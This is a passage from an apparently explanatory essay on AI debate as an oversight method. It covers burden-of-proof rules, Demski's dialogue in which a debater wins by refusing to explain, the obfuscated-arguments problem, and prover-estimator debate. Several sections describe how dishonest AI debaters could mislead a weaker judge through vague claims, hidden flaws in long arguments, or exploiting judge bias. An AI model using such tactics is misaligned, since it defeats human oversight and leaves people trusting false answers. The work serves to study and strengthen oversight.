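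**Nobody loses.** A draw removes the fixed advantage, but it gives both debaters a reason to stall when they are behind, even if a draw is worth only slightly more than a loss. Debaters who can choose their own answers can also draw by agreeing. In a reply to Demski, Vojta Kovařík suggested letting the second AI repeat the first AI's answer, with a draw as the default result. He thought this might lead to better behaviour at the end of training but would teach the debaters little along the way. Demski worried that two debaters running on the same neural network would agree early on, before their shared answer was any good. Rohin Shah proposed discarding rounds where the debaters agree and sampling new answers or a new question.

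**The judge makes a best guess.** Vanessa Kosoy defended this rule in the same discussion, arguing that the judge should give an honest opinion. The weaker side would then choose the answer the judge already finds plausible and try to keep the debate from changing the judge's mind. Demski objected that an honest opinion often fails to reward good arguing. If both debaters are still poor at debating, catching one in a lie is weak evidence that the other is right, so the debater who caught the lie may gain nothing. Kosoy replied that training could start from human debates, so that the system would not have to learn everything from wins and losses.

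**The burden depends on the claim.** Courts work this way, and the formal models described earlier can represent it. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* distinguishes a global burden, which covers the whole dispute, from local burdens that arise as the parties argue. The claimant might have the global burden of showing that the bridge is safe, while the challenger has a local burden of showing that somebody forged the records. The challenger then can't win just because nobody can check her forgery story.

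The weaker side responds by trying to shift the burden of proof through wording. For example, a claimant who says that the bridge is safe "unless the steel was faulty" is trying to make the challenger prove that the steel was faulty. Somebody has to decide whether that wording shifts the burden, and nobody can list every burden beforehand because the debaters make up most of their claims during the debate. They could argue about who bears the burden, but that would leave fewer turns for arguing about the bridge.

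### The debater that will not explain itself

Demski wrote an imaginary debate to show how a plausible rule can reward silence. Two AIs have to add up a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The designers hope that a debater will state the total, split the list in half and state the sum of each half. The opponent then says which sum is wrong, the debater splits that half again, and the process repeats. Nine halvings reduce a list of 1,024 numbers to a single pair, which the judge can check.

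In this debate, an AI loses if it is the first to say something the judge recognises as false. If neither does, the judge makes a best guess. The first AI says that the sum is 92 and gives no support, since it has no incentive to. The second says that the sum is 91, with 50 from the first half and 41 from the second. The first calls this a lie but will not say which half is wrong. It tells the judge that the first player can always pick the true answer, which leaves the second player to defend a false one. The judge has no better evidence, so the first AI wins.

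The first AI made only one statement about the numbers, and the judge could not check it. The second made three, and an error in any of them could have made it lose the debate. Under this rule, a debater that explains its answer takes a risk and gets no reward for it. Demski called the dialogue a parody, and it is not evidence of what trained debaters do. But the rule encourages the first AI's strategy, so a debater trained under it would have to go against its training to behave better.

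Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, proposed the best-known fix in a reply to Demski's question the next day. If nobody challenges a statement and rounds remain, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in those rounds. If no rounds remain, the judge makes a best guess. Christiano added that a debater who justifies an answer will beat one who neither justifies its own answer nor challenges that justification.

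Under Christiano's rule, the first AI can no longer just say "lie". Unless it challenges 50 or 41, the judge will treat both as defensible, and 91 wins. If it challenges one of them, the next round is about that half, and the second AI has to defend its figure for it. Each claim therefore stands until someone challenges it, and then the burden of proof falls on whoever made it.

The rule relies on the opponent to speak up. Christiano acknowledged that the opponent will often fail to do so early in training, so the judge's assumption will be false. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by disputing the point. Beth Barnes similarly said on AXRP that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent raised the relevant criticisms. An opponent may also stay silent because it cannot find the flaw.

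Demski saw a resemblance to school debating, where judges may accept any statement that goes unanswered, a practice that favours the last speaker. Christiano's rule limits this advantage, because a statement made with no rounds left gets no credit for going unchallenged. The judge should treat such a statement as a suspicion at most, unless it is self-evident. Demski also suggested ending the debate at a random moment, so that nobody knows which statement will be the last.

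None of this settles a claim when the debate is too short to resolve it. If the debaters have time to halve the 1,024 numbers only five times, they end with 32 numbers that the judge cannot add up. Christiano's rule then uses the best guess, and the judge's uncertainty about those 32 numbers carries over to the total. We still need a reason for making one side or the other bear that uncertainty.

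### What each mistake costs

One such reason is that the two mistakes may not be equally bad. Suppose that accepting a false claim does 9 units of harm, rejecting a true one does 1, and a correct decision does none. Let p be the probability that the claim is true.

1. Accepting the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 9(1 − p).
2. Rejecting the claim is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p.
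3. Accepting is cheaper when 9(1 − p) < p, which means 9 < 10p, or p > 0.9.

The city should therefore rely on the claim only if it is more than 90% likely to be true. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false acceptance divided by the sum of the two costs. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 900 and 100 also give 90%. Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) uses this point against the common argument that criminal trials need a strict standard because the stakes are high. High stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and multiplying both costs by the same number does not change the threshold.

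If wrongly deciding for either side is equally harmful, the threshold of proof is 50%, and Kaplow quotes judges and textbooks that defend the ordinary civil standard this way. He finds the defence weak, because nobody would set the threshold for surgery at a 50% chance of illness without asking how the operation affects the sick and the healthy.

The calculation changes if the city can wait for an inspection that costs 0.5 and will settle the question. Reopening the bridge has a lower expected cost than inspecting it only if 9(1 − p) < 0.5, which requires p to be above about 94%. Keeping it closed without an inspection has a lower expected cost than inspecting it only if p is below 50%. Between those figures, the city's best response is to leave the claim undecided and order the inspection.

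The harm each error would do is a good basis for the city's decision but a weaker one for the judge's. At 80%, the city should keep the bridge closed if it cannot order an inspection. But if the claimant also loses the debate, a well-supported claim gets the same result as a hopeless one. Kaplow emphasises that a burden of proof changes what people do long before any trial. A strict burden on the accuser weakens deterrence, while a lenient one makes people avoid harmless activities for fear of being wrongly held liable. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common-law standard may give people the best incentives even though it does not minimise expected error.

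A debate designer faces a similar conflict. If only claims above 90% win, claimants will avoid useful claims that they could raise only to 80%, and challengers will work to keep claims below 90%. The city can use the 90% threshold for its own decision without having the judge use it to pick the loser.

### Grounds from law and competitive debating

Courts have other reasons for placing a burden, and those reasons sometimes conflict. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, challenged his school district's education plan for him and wanted the district to pay for a private school. The administrative law judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The administrative law judge reconsidered the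 case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were asking for relief. It started from the ordinary rule that whoever wants a court to change the status quo should justify the change. The same rule would put the burden on a school district that challenged an existing plan.

The Court thought the parents' best argument was about access to evidence. Fairness normally means that nobody should have to prove facts only the opponent knows, and school districts know far more about schools than parents do. The Court replied that this principle has many exceptions, and that the law already gave parents the right to see the school's records and get an independent evaluation, so it did not move the burden to the districts. *Preponderance of Evidence* also studies litigants with unequal access to evidence, and derives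 the best placement of the burden from the incentives each placement creates.

Justice Ginsburg dissented. She thought the district should have to defend the plan because it had written it, knew more and had a legal duty to provide one. She also noted that the district offered Brian a suitable programme only after the lower court had given it the burden. If she was right that the burden led to the offer, it made the district do better work as well as settling a close case.

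In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, under which a worker claiming benefits won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner, had won his claim for black lung disease this way. The Court rejected the rule because a federal statute puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order. Most of its opinion concerns what lawyers meant by "burden of proof" in 1946, when Congress passed the statute. The Court therefore decided who had the authority to place the burden, but not whether wrongly refusing a sick miner is worse than wrongly paying a healthy one.

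American policy debate, a form of competitive debating, has a convention much like the one in *Schaffer*. One team proposes a change of policy and the other opposes it. If the judge remains undecided, the opposing team traditionally wins, and debaters say that team has presumption. If the opposing team offers a rival plan, many judges give presumption to whichever plan changes less.

The burden could also fall on whoever made the claim specific, but this can backfire. In Demski's dialogue, the second AI gave exact figures for each half, and those figures were all that anyone could attack. Putting the burden on the more specific debater gives both debaters a reason to be vague, and Barnes and colleagues already had trouble with dishonest debaters who avoided giving precise answers. It seems better to require a debater who makes a vague claim to make it precise or lose on it. Once the claim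 is precise, the opponent has to say which part is wrong, and only then does the debater who made it have to defend that part.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* reports that Hahn and Oaksford doubt legal burdens belong outside the courts, calling their use in less structured conversation a "hasty transference" from law. The paper replies that trials and everyday arguments share enough structure for the comparison to be useful. An AI debate has fixed turns and a judge, so it is closer to a trial than most conversations are. But the Supreme Court expected few cases to be evenly balanced, whereas a debate judge who needs 90% certainty may be undecided much more often.

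### When both debaters are copies of one model

The parties in *Schaffer* were a family and a school district. *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that the debaters in AI debate are copies of one AI, trained to argue for "yes" and "no" or for alternative answers. This difference weakens some of the grounds for assigning the burden of proof more than others.

| Ground | Between two people | Between two copies of one model |
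|---|---|---|
| cost of errors | depends on the harm each mistake does | unchanged, because the harm falls on the users |
| access to evidence | one party may hold the records | mostly disappears |
| asking for a change | the person who wants the change should justify it | still matters for the user's decision, but neither copy has a position to protect |
| specificity | a precise claim gives the opponent something to test | unchanged |

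Access to evidence can matter again if only one copy can open a document or run a search. The designer can usually fix that by giving both copies the same access, as the law in *Schaffer* gave the parents access to the school's records. The copies may also prepare differently, since each can concentrate on its own side. But the largest gap in knowledge is between the debaters and the judge, and shifting the burden between the copies does not close it.

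Justice Stevens joined the majority in *Schaffer* partly because he thought courts should presume that school officials do their jobs properly. A judge in an AI debate has no comparable reason to trust one copy over another, unless the copies had different opportunities, as in Demski's dialogue, where the first player could take the true answer. Demski considered hiding from the judge which AI had answered first, but feared that the debaters would find ways to argue about the order.

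The designer can easily treat the debaters fairly by running every debate twice and having them swap sides, so that each bears the burden of proof once. But if the claimant loses whenever doubt remains, a true claim that is hard to prove will lose both times. The reason to place the burden carefully is therefore that it affects which claims win.

### Two claimants and no challenger

The rule "the claimant loses" works only when one debater is the claimant. In a debate between rival answers, such as Alaska and Bali, both debaters are claimants. If neither proves its answer, both lose under this rule, but a zero-sum game needs a winner. The rule "the challenger loses" has the same problem.

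Suppose the judge thinks Alaska is 45% likely to be the best destination, Bali 35%, and somewhere else 20%. Neither debater's answer reaches 50%. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that the ordinary civil standard should be a ratio of probabilities rather than an absolute threshold of 50%. If the judge compares the two answers this way, Alaska leads by 45 to 35 and the debater who chose it wins. The judge can name this winner without advising the traveller to book Alaska, which is still more likely wrong than right.

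A ratio doesn't help if the two answers are equally likely. Demski had understood debate to give ties to the first player, so that the second would have a reason to choose a different answer. But if the first player has already taken the best answer, the second player's best option is a plausible lie. A judge who knows this will trust the first player more. This is how the unhelpful AI won its debate about the sum.

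Kosoy's alternative was to ask a yes-or-no question and assign one AI to each side. Again, only one debater has a claim to prove, but whoever writes the question chooses which one. Suppose a claim wins only if the judge thinks it is more than 90% likely, and the judge thinks a bridge is 60% likely to be safe. The debater arguing for safety loses if the question is "Is the bridge safe?", and the other debater loses if it is "Is the bridge unsafe?", because the judge thinks her claim is only 40% likely.

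The wording of the question matters much more when the standard of proof is demanding. Let s be the probability that a claimant has to exceed, with s at least 50%. If the probability of the original claim is between 1 − s and s, neither that claim nor its negation meets the standard, so reversing the question changes the winner. At a standard of 50%, this happens only in an exact tie. At 90%, it happens whenever the probability is between 10% and 90%.

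A designer can set the burden of proof by how bad each mistake would be, which doesn't depend on how the question is worded. If reopening an unsafe bridge is nine times as bad as keeping a safe one closed, the city should reopen it only when the probability that it is safe is above 90%. That is the same as keeping it closed whenever the probability that it is unsafe is at least 10%. The designer can then state the burden in terms of the action, as "whoever wants the bridge reopened must show that it is safe".

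Asking who wants a change gives the same answer for the bridge but is less reliable elsewhere. In *Schaffer*, the majority saw the parents as the ones seeking relief, while Justice Ginsburg saw the district as the one seeking acceptance of its plan. A question about where to go on holiday may have no status quo. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* says that when people deliberate about what to do, nobody has a burden until they make a proposal. That seems right for the holiday, but if one person proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, both have a burden and we still can't break the tie.

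Scott Garrabrant proposed a different structure, which Demski describes in a simplified form. Each of two teams has a defender, who argues for the team's own claim, and a critic, who attacks the other team's claim. The rule "the claimant loses" now makes sense for each claim. If both claims stay undecided, each team loses on its own claim and wins on the other team's, so the rule no longer favours either team. A judge who has to pick a winner must still decide which team argued better.

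Demski credits Misha Yagudin with pointing out another drawback of yes-or-no questions. The best answer is often "it depends" or "both are wrong", and a debater assigned to "yes" or "no" cannot give it.

### The verifier who is not convinced

In an interactive proof, a well-studied model in computer science, the claimant always bears the burden of proof. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier rejects the statement unless convinced. A good protocol is complete, meaning that an honest prover will very probably convince the verifier of a true statement, and sound, meaning that no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

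In an interactive proof, rejection is acceptable because completeness guarantees that an honest prover is rarely rejected. But rejection is poor evidence that the statement is false, since the prover may have blundered or refused to answer. To learn that a statement is false, the verifier needs a proof of its negation, which may be much harder to give. For example, someone can show that a contract contains a contradiction by pointing to two clauses, but showing that it contains none requires accounting for every pair. Reversing the question can therefore change how much has to be proved, as well as who has to prove it.

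AI debate adds a second prover who argues for the opposite answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define completeness and soundness for this setting too. Together, the two conditions require an honest debater for the correct answer to win with a probability above one half, whatever the opponent does. A "no" verdict is now evidence for "no", because if the answer were "yes", an honest debater for "yes" would probably have won. In their main result for human judges who may disagree, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. If the honest side had exactly a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent debates, the majority verdict would be wrong about 2% of the time.

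In one of their protocols, the claimant writes out every step of the working, the challenger names one step as wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. If the step is correct, the claimant wins. Neither debater can win by being vague, because the verifier needs written working from the claimant and a specific step from the challenger. Under this protocol, the first AI in Demski's dialogue would have had to show its working, and the second would then have had to find the error.

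Brown-Cohen and colleagues also deal with disagreement among judges. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the claimant leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. Because people may disagree about whether the flaw is real, the claimant has to predict what share of them would see a flaw, say 75%. If the challenger objects, human raters look at the study, and the claimant wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The claim can be decided even when the raters disagree, because it is a prediction of how they will split.

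In their model, each query to human judgement returns a yes or a no, though the answer may vary from person to person, so a judge cannot be undecided. Suppose we add a third reply, "I can't tell", and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to a step that gets it. If the verifier then rejects the claim, completeness fails, because an honest claimant can lose with a true answer. Accepting the claim instead breaks soundness, because a dishonest claimant can win with a false answer. The theorems don't determine which failure to prefer, so the choice depends on how bad each error is. Where a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the verifier should reject the claim to protect soundness.

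## What if neither debater can find the flaw?

If the claimant has to write out every step and the challenger wins by naming a wrong one, the challenger must be able to find it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that in debates between people, the dishonest side could often give a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it, and neither side knew where. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and said they had no fix for it.

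### What the judge sees

The judges of these physics debates had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning, but each had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument without already knowing the answer. The researchers' stricter rules against evasive debaters did not stop obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying.

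An honest opponent of an obfuscated argument knows that the conclusion is false but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the debaters disagree about whether a flaw is too likely for the judge to trust the argument. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, because almost all the steps are correct even in the flawed argument.

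A judge can't identify the unsound argument by its length, because honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano show two honest argument trees, each with about 30 statements even though less than half of the tree is written out. The probabilities the debaters gave to a leaf never differed by more than about 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. These small differences matter because they add up. If a conclusion needs 30 independent steps, the probability that all of them hold is about 74% when each is 99% likely, but about 29% when each is 96% likely.

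The honest debater may also know the answer for reasons that are hard to explain. A physicist can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer from years of solving similar problems, yet be unable to write an argument that supports that much confidence and that a layperson could check at every step.

Every leaf the judge checks is labelled *in*, but the challenger still makes the general objection that some step is wrong. The challenger cannot establish this objection, and the claimant cannot refute it without going through all the steps, so both the objection and the claim stay undecided. Christiano's rule that unchallenged statements stand doesn't help, because the challenger does object but cannot say where the error is.

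### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used to test factoring methods, has factors other than 1 and itself. Computers can quickly establish that such a number is composite, meaning it has such factors, but no known practical method finds them.

The honest debater says that it does, because a reliable test classifies it as composite. She supports the test with two claims:

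- A certain lemma is true.
- If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater says that it has no factors, and also makes two claims:

- No factor is smaller than some number X.
- No factor is larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest debater's claims is false, but she doesn't know which. If she could always tell which claim to object to, she could factor the number. The dishonest debater can give the same reply to her argument, saying that one of her two claims must be wrong but he doesn't know which. If both debaters keep dividing their claims into smaller ones, each argument ends in a statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. That statement is false only if it is in his argument and the debate happens to arrive at a factor, which is rare.

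Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look very different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about the test is much easier than factoring. If nobody then found a mistake in either argument, that would be good evidence for hers but poor evidence for her opponent's. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano were concerned with practical cases where the two arguments look alike, and they noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

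### Twenty clean checks

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, all of which must hold. Before checking anything, the judge sees a 50% chance that every step is correct and a 50% chance that exactly one step, at a random place, is flawed. The judge then checks 20 steps and finds nothing wrong.

1. If there is a flaw, the chance of finding it is 20/1,024, or about 2%.
2. The chance of 20 clean checks is therefore about 98% if the argument is flawed and 100% if it is sound.
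3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is sound is now 1/(1 + 0.98), or about 50.5%.

| Steps checked without finding a flaw | Chance of having found a flaw if there is one | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 9.8% | 52.6% |
| 512 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 911 | 89.0% | 90.1% |

The judge would have to check 911 of the 1,024 steps to become more than 90% confident. A debate that follows one branch is much less likely to find the flaw than 20 checks are. It reaches a single step after ten halvings, and a challenger who has to guess at each halving has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the flawed one.

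Suppose there are 100 such debates, 50 with a sound argument and 50 with a flawed one. Twenty checks in each debate will expose about one flawed argument in total. That leaves about 99 undecided claims, 50 with sound arguments and about 49 with flawed ones. If the claimant loses when doubt remains, the judge rejects all 50 sound arguments. If the challenger loses, the judge accepts all 49 flawed ones. A judge who makes a best guess also accepts all 99, since each is slightly more likely to be sound than not.

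None of the default rules can separate the two groups, because a default rule only determines which kind of error the judge will make. If the two errors carry losses of 9 and 1, as in the bridge example, and every flawed argument has a false conclusion, the total loss is 50 units when the judge rules against the claimant and about 441 when the judge rules against the challenger.

Random checks work much better on an argument whose conclusion holds despite a few mistakes. Suppose the conclusion is wrong only if at least 100 of the 1,024 steps are flawed. With 100 flawed steps, 20 random checks would find a flaw about 87% of the time. If the argument is equally likely to have 100 flaws or none, 20 clean checks raise the probability that it has none from 50% to about 89%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single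 flaw, or robust enough to fail only when it has many.

A challenger adds little unless it can spot errors better than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested language models on code and logic tasks and found that debate helped a weaker judge only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In two pairings where their abilities were about equal, debate made no difference. A program could verify the answers to these tasks, so the experiment did not test obfuscated arguments directly.

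### Two earlier ways around the problem

The debaters could write out the complete argument so that a program trained to imitate a human judge can check all of it. Barnes and Christiano accept that this works when the argument is short enough, but debate was supposed to handle arguments too long for anyone to write out. Earlier proofs that it could do so assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. They said that with realistic debaters, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

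*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why debate becomes less efficient when the challenger can't locate the flaw. If an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each needs another 1,000 steps to justify to a human, the full argument has about a million steps. A debate that follows one branch would need only about 2,000, because the claimant justifies only the step that the challenger disputes. But if the challenger doesn't know which step to dispute, she has to go through all the justifications, so the debate is no shorter than the full argument.

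The same work suggests letting the challenger test the claimant. She gives him problems similar to the disputed ones, but constructed so that she knows the answers. In the factoring example, she could multiply two large primes and ask him whether the product has a factor below some number. If he can't answer, the judge learns that he has no reliable way of answering such questions, and that his confidence about RSA-2048 is weak evidence. This approach works in some examples and fails in others.

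Reducing how much the judge reads does not solve the problem either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any problem debate can decide can be decided with a judge who reads only a tiny part of the transcript, where the number of bits read grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. But an obfuscated argument is hard because the honest debater cannot find the part the judge should read.

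### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the challenger doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version. The claimant becomes the prover, and the challenger becomes the estimator, whose only task is to state probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

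1. The prover answers a question with yes or no. The estimator says how likely it is that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks his claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
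5. He breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until the final round, when a human judge rules on the subclaim that is left.

In the final round, the judge's ruling counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover said "too low", he receives the ruling minus the estimate. If he said "too high", he receives the estimate minus the ruling, and if he said "about right", he receives nothing. The estimator's payoff is the negative of his. Suppose she estimated 0.9 for a subclaim and he said "too low". He gains 0.1 if the judge rules it true and loses 0.9 if false. The estimator loses only if the prover correctly identifies the direction of her error, whereas an ordinary scoring rule would penalize a forecaster for any inaccuracy.

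Earlier rounds have no ruling, so the protocol compares the estimator's old probability with her new ones. Suppose she gave the main claim a probability of 0.2, and it is true exactly when two subclaims are both true. If she then gives each subclaim 0.9, regardless of whether the other is true, her new probabilities imply 0.81 for the main claim. The protocol makes the comparison by drawing the truth of each subclaim at random from her probabilities and checking whether the main claim comes out true. A prover who had said 0.2 was too low gains 0.61 on average. The estimator is therefore penalized for inconsistency if she denies the main claim and then tells the truth about its parts.

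Each round counts for more than the one before by a constant factor, so even if the estimator keeps up a lie for several rounds, an honest prover can recover all his losses in the round where she contradicts herself or the judge contradicts her. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with his answer, which gives him a reason to choose an answer that she will find likely.

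Suppose the prover falsely claims that RSA-2048 has no factors and splits this into two subclaims, "none below X" and "none above X". The estimator knows that the number is composite, so she gives the main claim a probability of 0. She has no idea where the factors are, so she gives the first subclaim 0.5. If the first is true, the second must be false, so she gives the second a conditional probability of 0. The probability that both are true is then 0.5 × 0 = 0, which agrees with her estimate for the main claim.

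The prover must now find an error in one of these figures. If he chooses the first subclaim, he has to say whether 0.5 is too low or too high, and he knows no more about the factors than the estimator does. If either answer has a 50% chance of being right, he is as likely to gain 0.5 as to lose it. He therefore gains nothing on average, and the estimator achieves this without finding a factor.

The same thing happens in the argument with 1,024 steps if the debaters know that exactly one is flawed. The estimator gives each step a 1,023/1,024 probability of being correct. If the prover picks a step at random and calls the estimate too low, he gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 of 1,024 cases and loses 1,023/1,024 in the other, so his expected gain is zero.

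Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Whatever strategy the prover uses, some estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can give probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. They also say that the estimator wins if neither player can locate a flaw. The payoffs therefore place the burden of persuasion on the prover, who can meet it by showing that the estimator's doubts are mistaken.

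### The stability assumption

An estimator can also use this method dishonestly. Suppose a true claim has 100 steps, all correct and all necessary. The estimator says the claim is false because exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one, so she gives each a 99% probability of being correct. The prover knows each estimate is too low, but only by one percentage point, so he gains just 0.01 when the judge rules on a step. An honest estimator would give the same figures if one step really were wrong and she couldn't tell which. The average payoff would then be 0, so the payoffs barely distinguish a sound argument from an obfuscated one.

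Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that an honest prover can win only for stable arguments, in which small errors about the subclaims cause only limited errors about the main claim. In the corrected definition, if the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the main claim may be off by at most ρε, where ρ limits how much an error can grow in one round.

Suppose the claim that a bridge is safe rests on nine accurate test reports, and the estimator gives each a 99% probability of being accurate, which is one percentage point too low. If the claim needs all nine reports, her errors can lower its probability by up to nine points, so ρ is 9. If any five are enough, the claim fails only when at least five reports are wrong. By her estimates, the expected number of wrong reports is 0.09, so the chance of five or more is at most 0.09/5, or 1.8%, and ρ is 1.8.

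| What the main claim needs | ρ | ρ³, for three levels of nine subclaims each |
|---|---|---|
| all nine subclaims | 9 | 729 |
| any five of the nine | 1.8 | about 6 |

The last column shows roughly how many debates are needed to get a useful training signal. When every subclaim is necessary, the new protocol does no better than a challenger who picks subclaims at random, who would also need about 729 debates to catch one flaw. The same is true of the argument with 1,024 steps, where both halves must hold at each split, so ρ is 2 and ten halvings give 2^10 = 1,024.

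Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol needs stability "only for usefulness, not safety". Safety here means soundness, which holds even if the argument is unstable, and usefulness means completeness, which requires a stable argument. If the claimant has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them, just as a rule that the claimant loses undecided claims would. If the claimant has even one stable argument, training gives the claimant a reason to use it.

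Stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the claims the human judge rules on. The proof uses an old method of correcting errors by majority vote. In practice, someone has to know that the evidence is independent, because nine test reports provide much less support if they all rely on the same faulty instrument. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask whether a human judge could tell if even three pieces of evidence are independent.

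Mathematical proofs are a difficulty because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and keep the new protocol for claims that rest on empirical evidence. For computer code, the prover could supply many tests, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any single test.

The 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem. The first definition of stability limited the error in each subclaim's probability given the earlier subclaims, while the corrected one limits the error in its overall probability. This matters because an estimator can claim that subclaims tend to be wrong together. In the bridge example, suppose she gives a 1.8% chance that five of the nine reports, chosen at random, are all wrong. Each report then has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but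 the main claim fails 1.8% of the time. If the reports were wrong independently, each with a 1% chance, five or more would be wrong only about once in 80 million cases.

### Conditions on the safety result

The safety result assumes that the estimator knows what the prover knows. A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if the prover can locate the flaw and the estimator can't. Irving replied that in the model, both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one AI would. If the prover is a stronger or very different AI, it can steer the debate in ways the estimator can't counter.

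The proof also leaves open how to train the estimator in practice. It shows that an estimator of limited size exists, but it constructs the estimator's probabilities by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, which nobody has in the cases where debate would be useful. The estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so the prover may offer only a few at a time. Training has to find such an estimator, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to its current strategy.

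Even then, the guarantee covers average payoffs over many questions. The payoff on a single question is only imperfectly related to whether the answer is correct, so a positive payoff for the prover doesn't show that his claim is true.

The human rulings in the final round can also be biased. Charlie Steiner asked what the estimator could do if people always rated pleasant claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable, since the prover writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue and said protocols might withstand some kinds of it.

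### Does the protocol avoid obfuscation?

Barnes, who with Christiano had first reported the problem, praised the technical work in a comment on the 2025 post, but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She found the title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", "a bit misleading" and expected the next version to change it. Irving replied "I agree with this!" and then discussed experiments. The July 2026 revision keeps the title, although the claim in its abstract is only to mitigate the problem.

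Jacob Pfau asked Barnes why the result shouldn't change people's views. He thought that if obfuscation only prevents honest debaters from winning with true claims, many people who had worried about it should find the new protocol significant. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way, since a judge can avoid accepting false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 report.

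The definition of stability supports Barnes on those examples, because the honest physics arguments were long and an error in any step could ruin them. But the protocol can still reward a long argument if it is stable. How much this helps depends on how many true claims have stable arguments, which Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open.

Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscation may be rare in practice. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence, and it may be harder than she had thought to construct convincing obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims. Second, somebody may design a protocol that recognises when the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. In the RSA-2048 example, mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, but not which range of numbers contains a factor. A judge who could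 verify this difference would have good reason to trust the honest proof, even if it were long and every step were necessary.

Theoretical work has continued with *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which uses the same mathematical framework, in which a protocol should solve as many kinds of problem as possible with few questions to the human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists prover-estimator debate among the theoretical proposals and says it is meant to mitigate obfuscated arguments. In his exchange with Barnes, Irving said that most experiments on debate and similar methods since the 2020 report had too little statistical power to detect obfuscation. If he is right, an experiment's failure to find obfuscation is little evidence that the problem is rare.

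## Can judges tell an undecided claim from a decided one?

A rule for undecided claims only helps if judges notice when a debate leaves a claim undecided. A judge may pick a winner when the arguments are balanced, or report doubt about a claim that the arguments settle. In several experiments, researchers have asked people to evaluate small sets of conflicting arguments and compared their answers with the labels that each semantics assigns. People doubted much more when the task was hard, so their doubt doesn't always mean that the arguments are balanced.

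### Confidence before and after an objection

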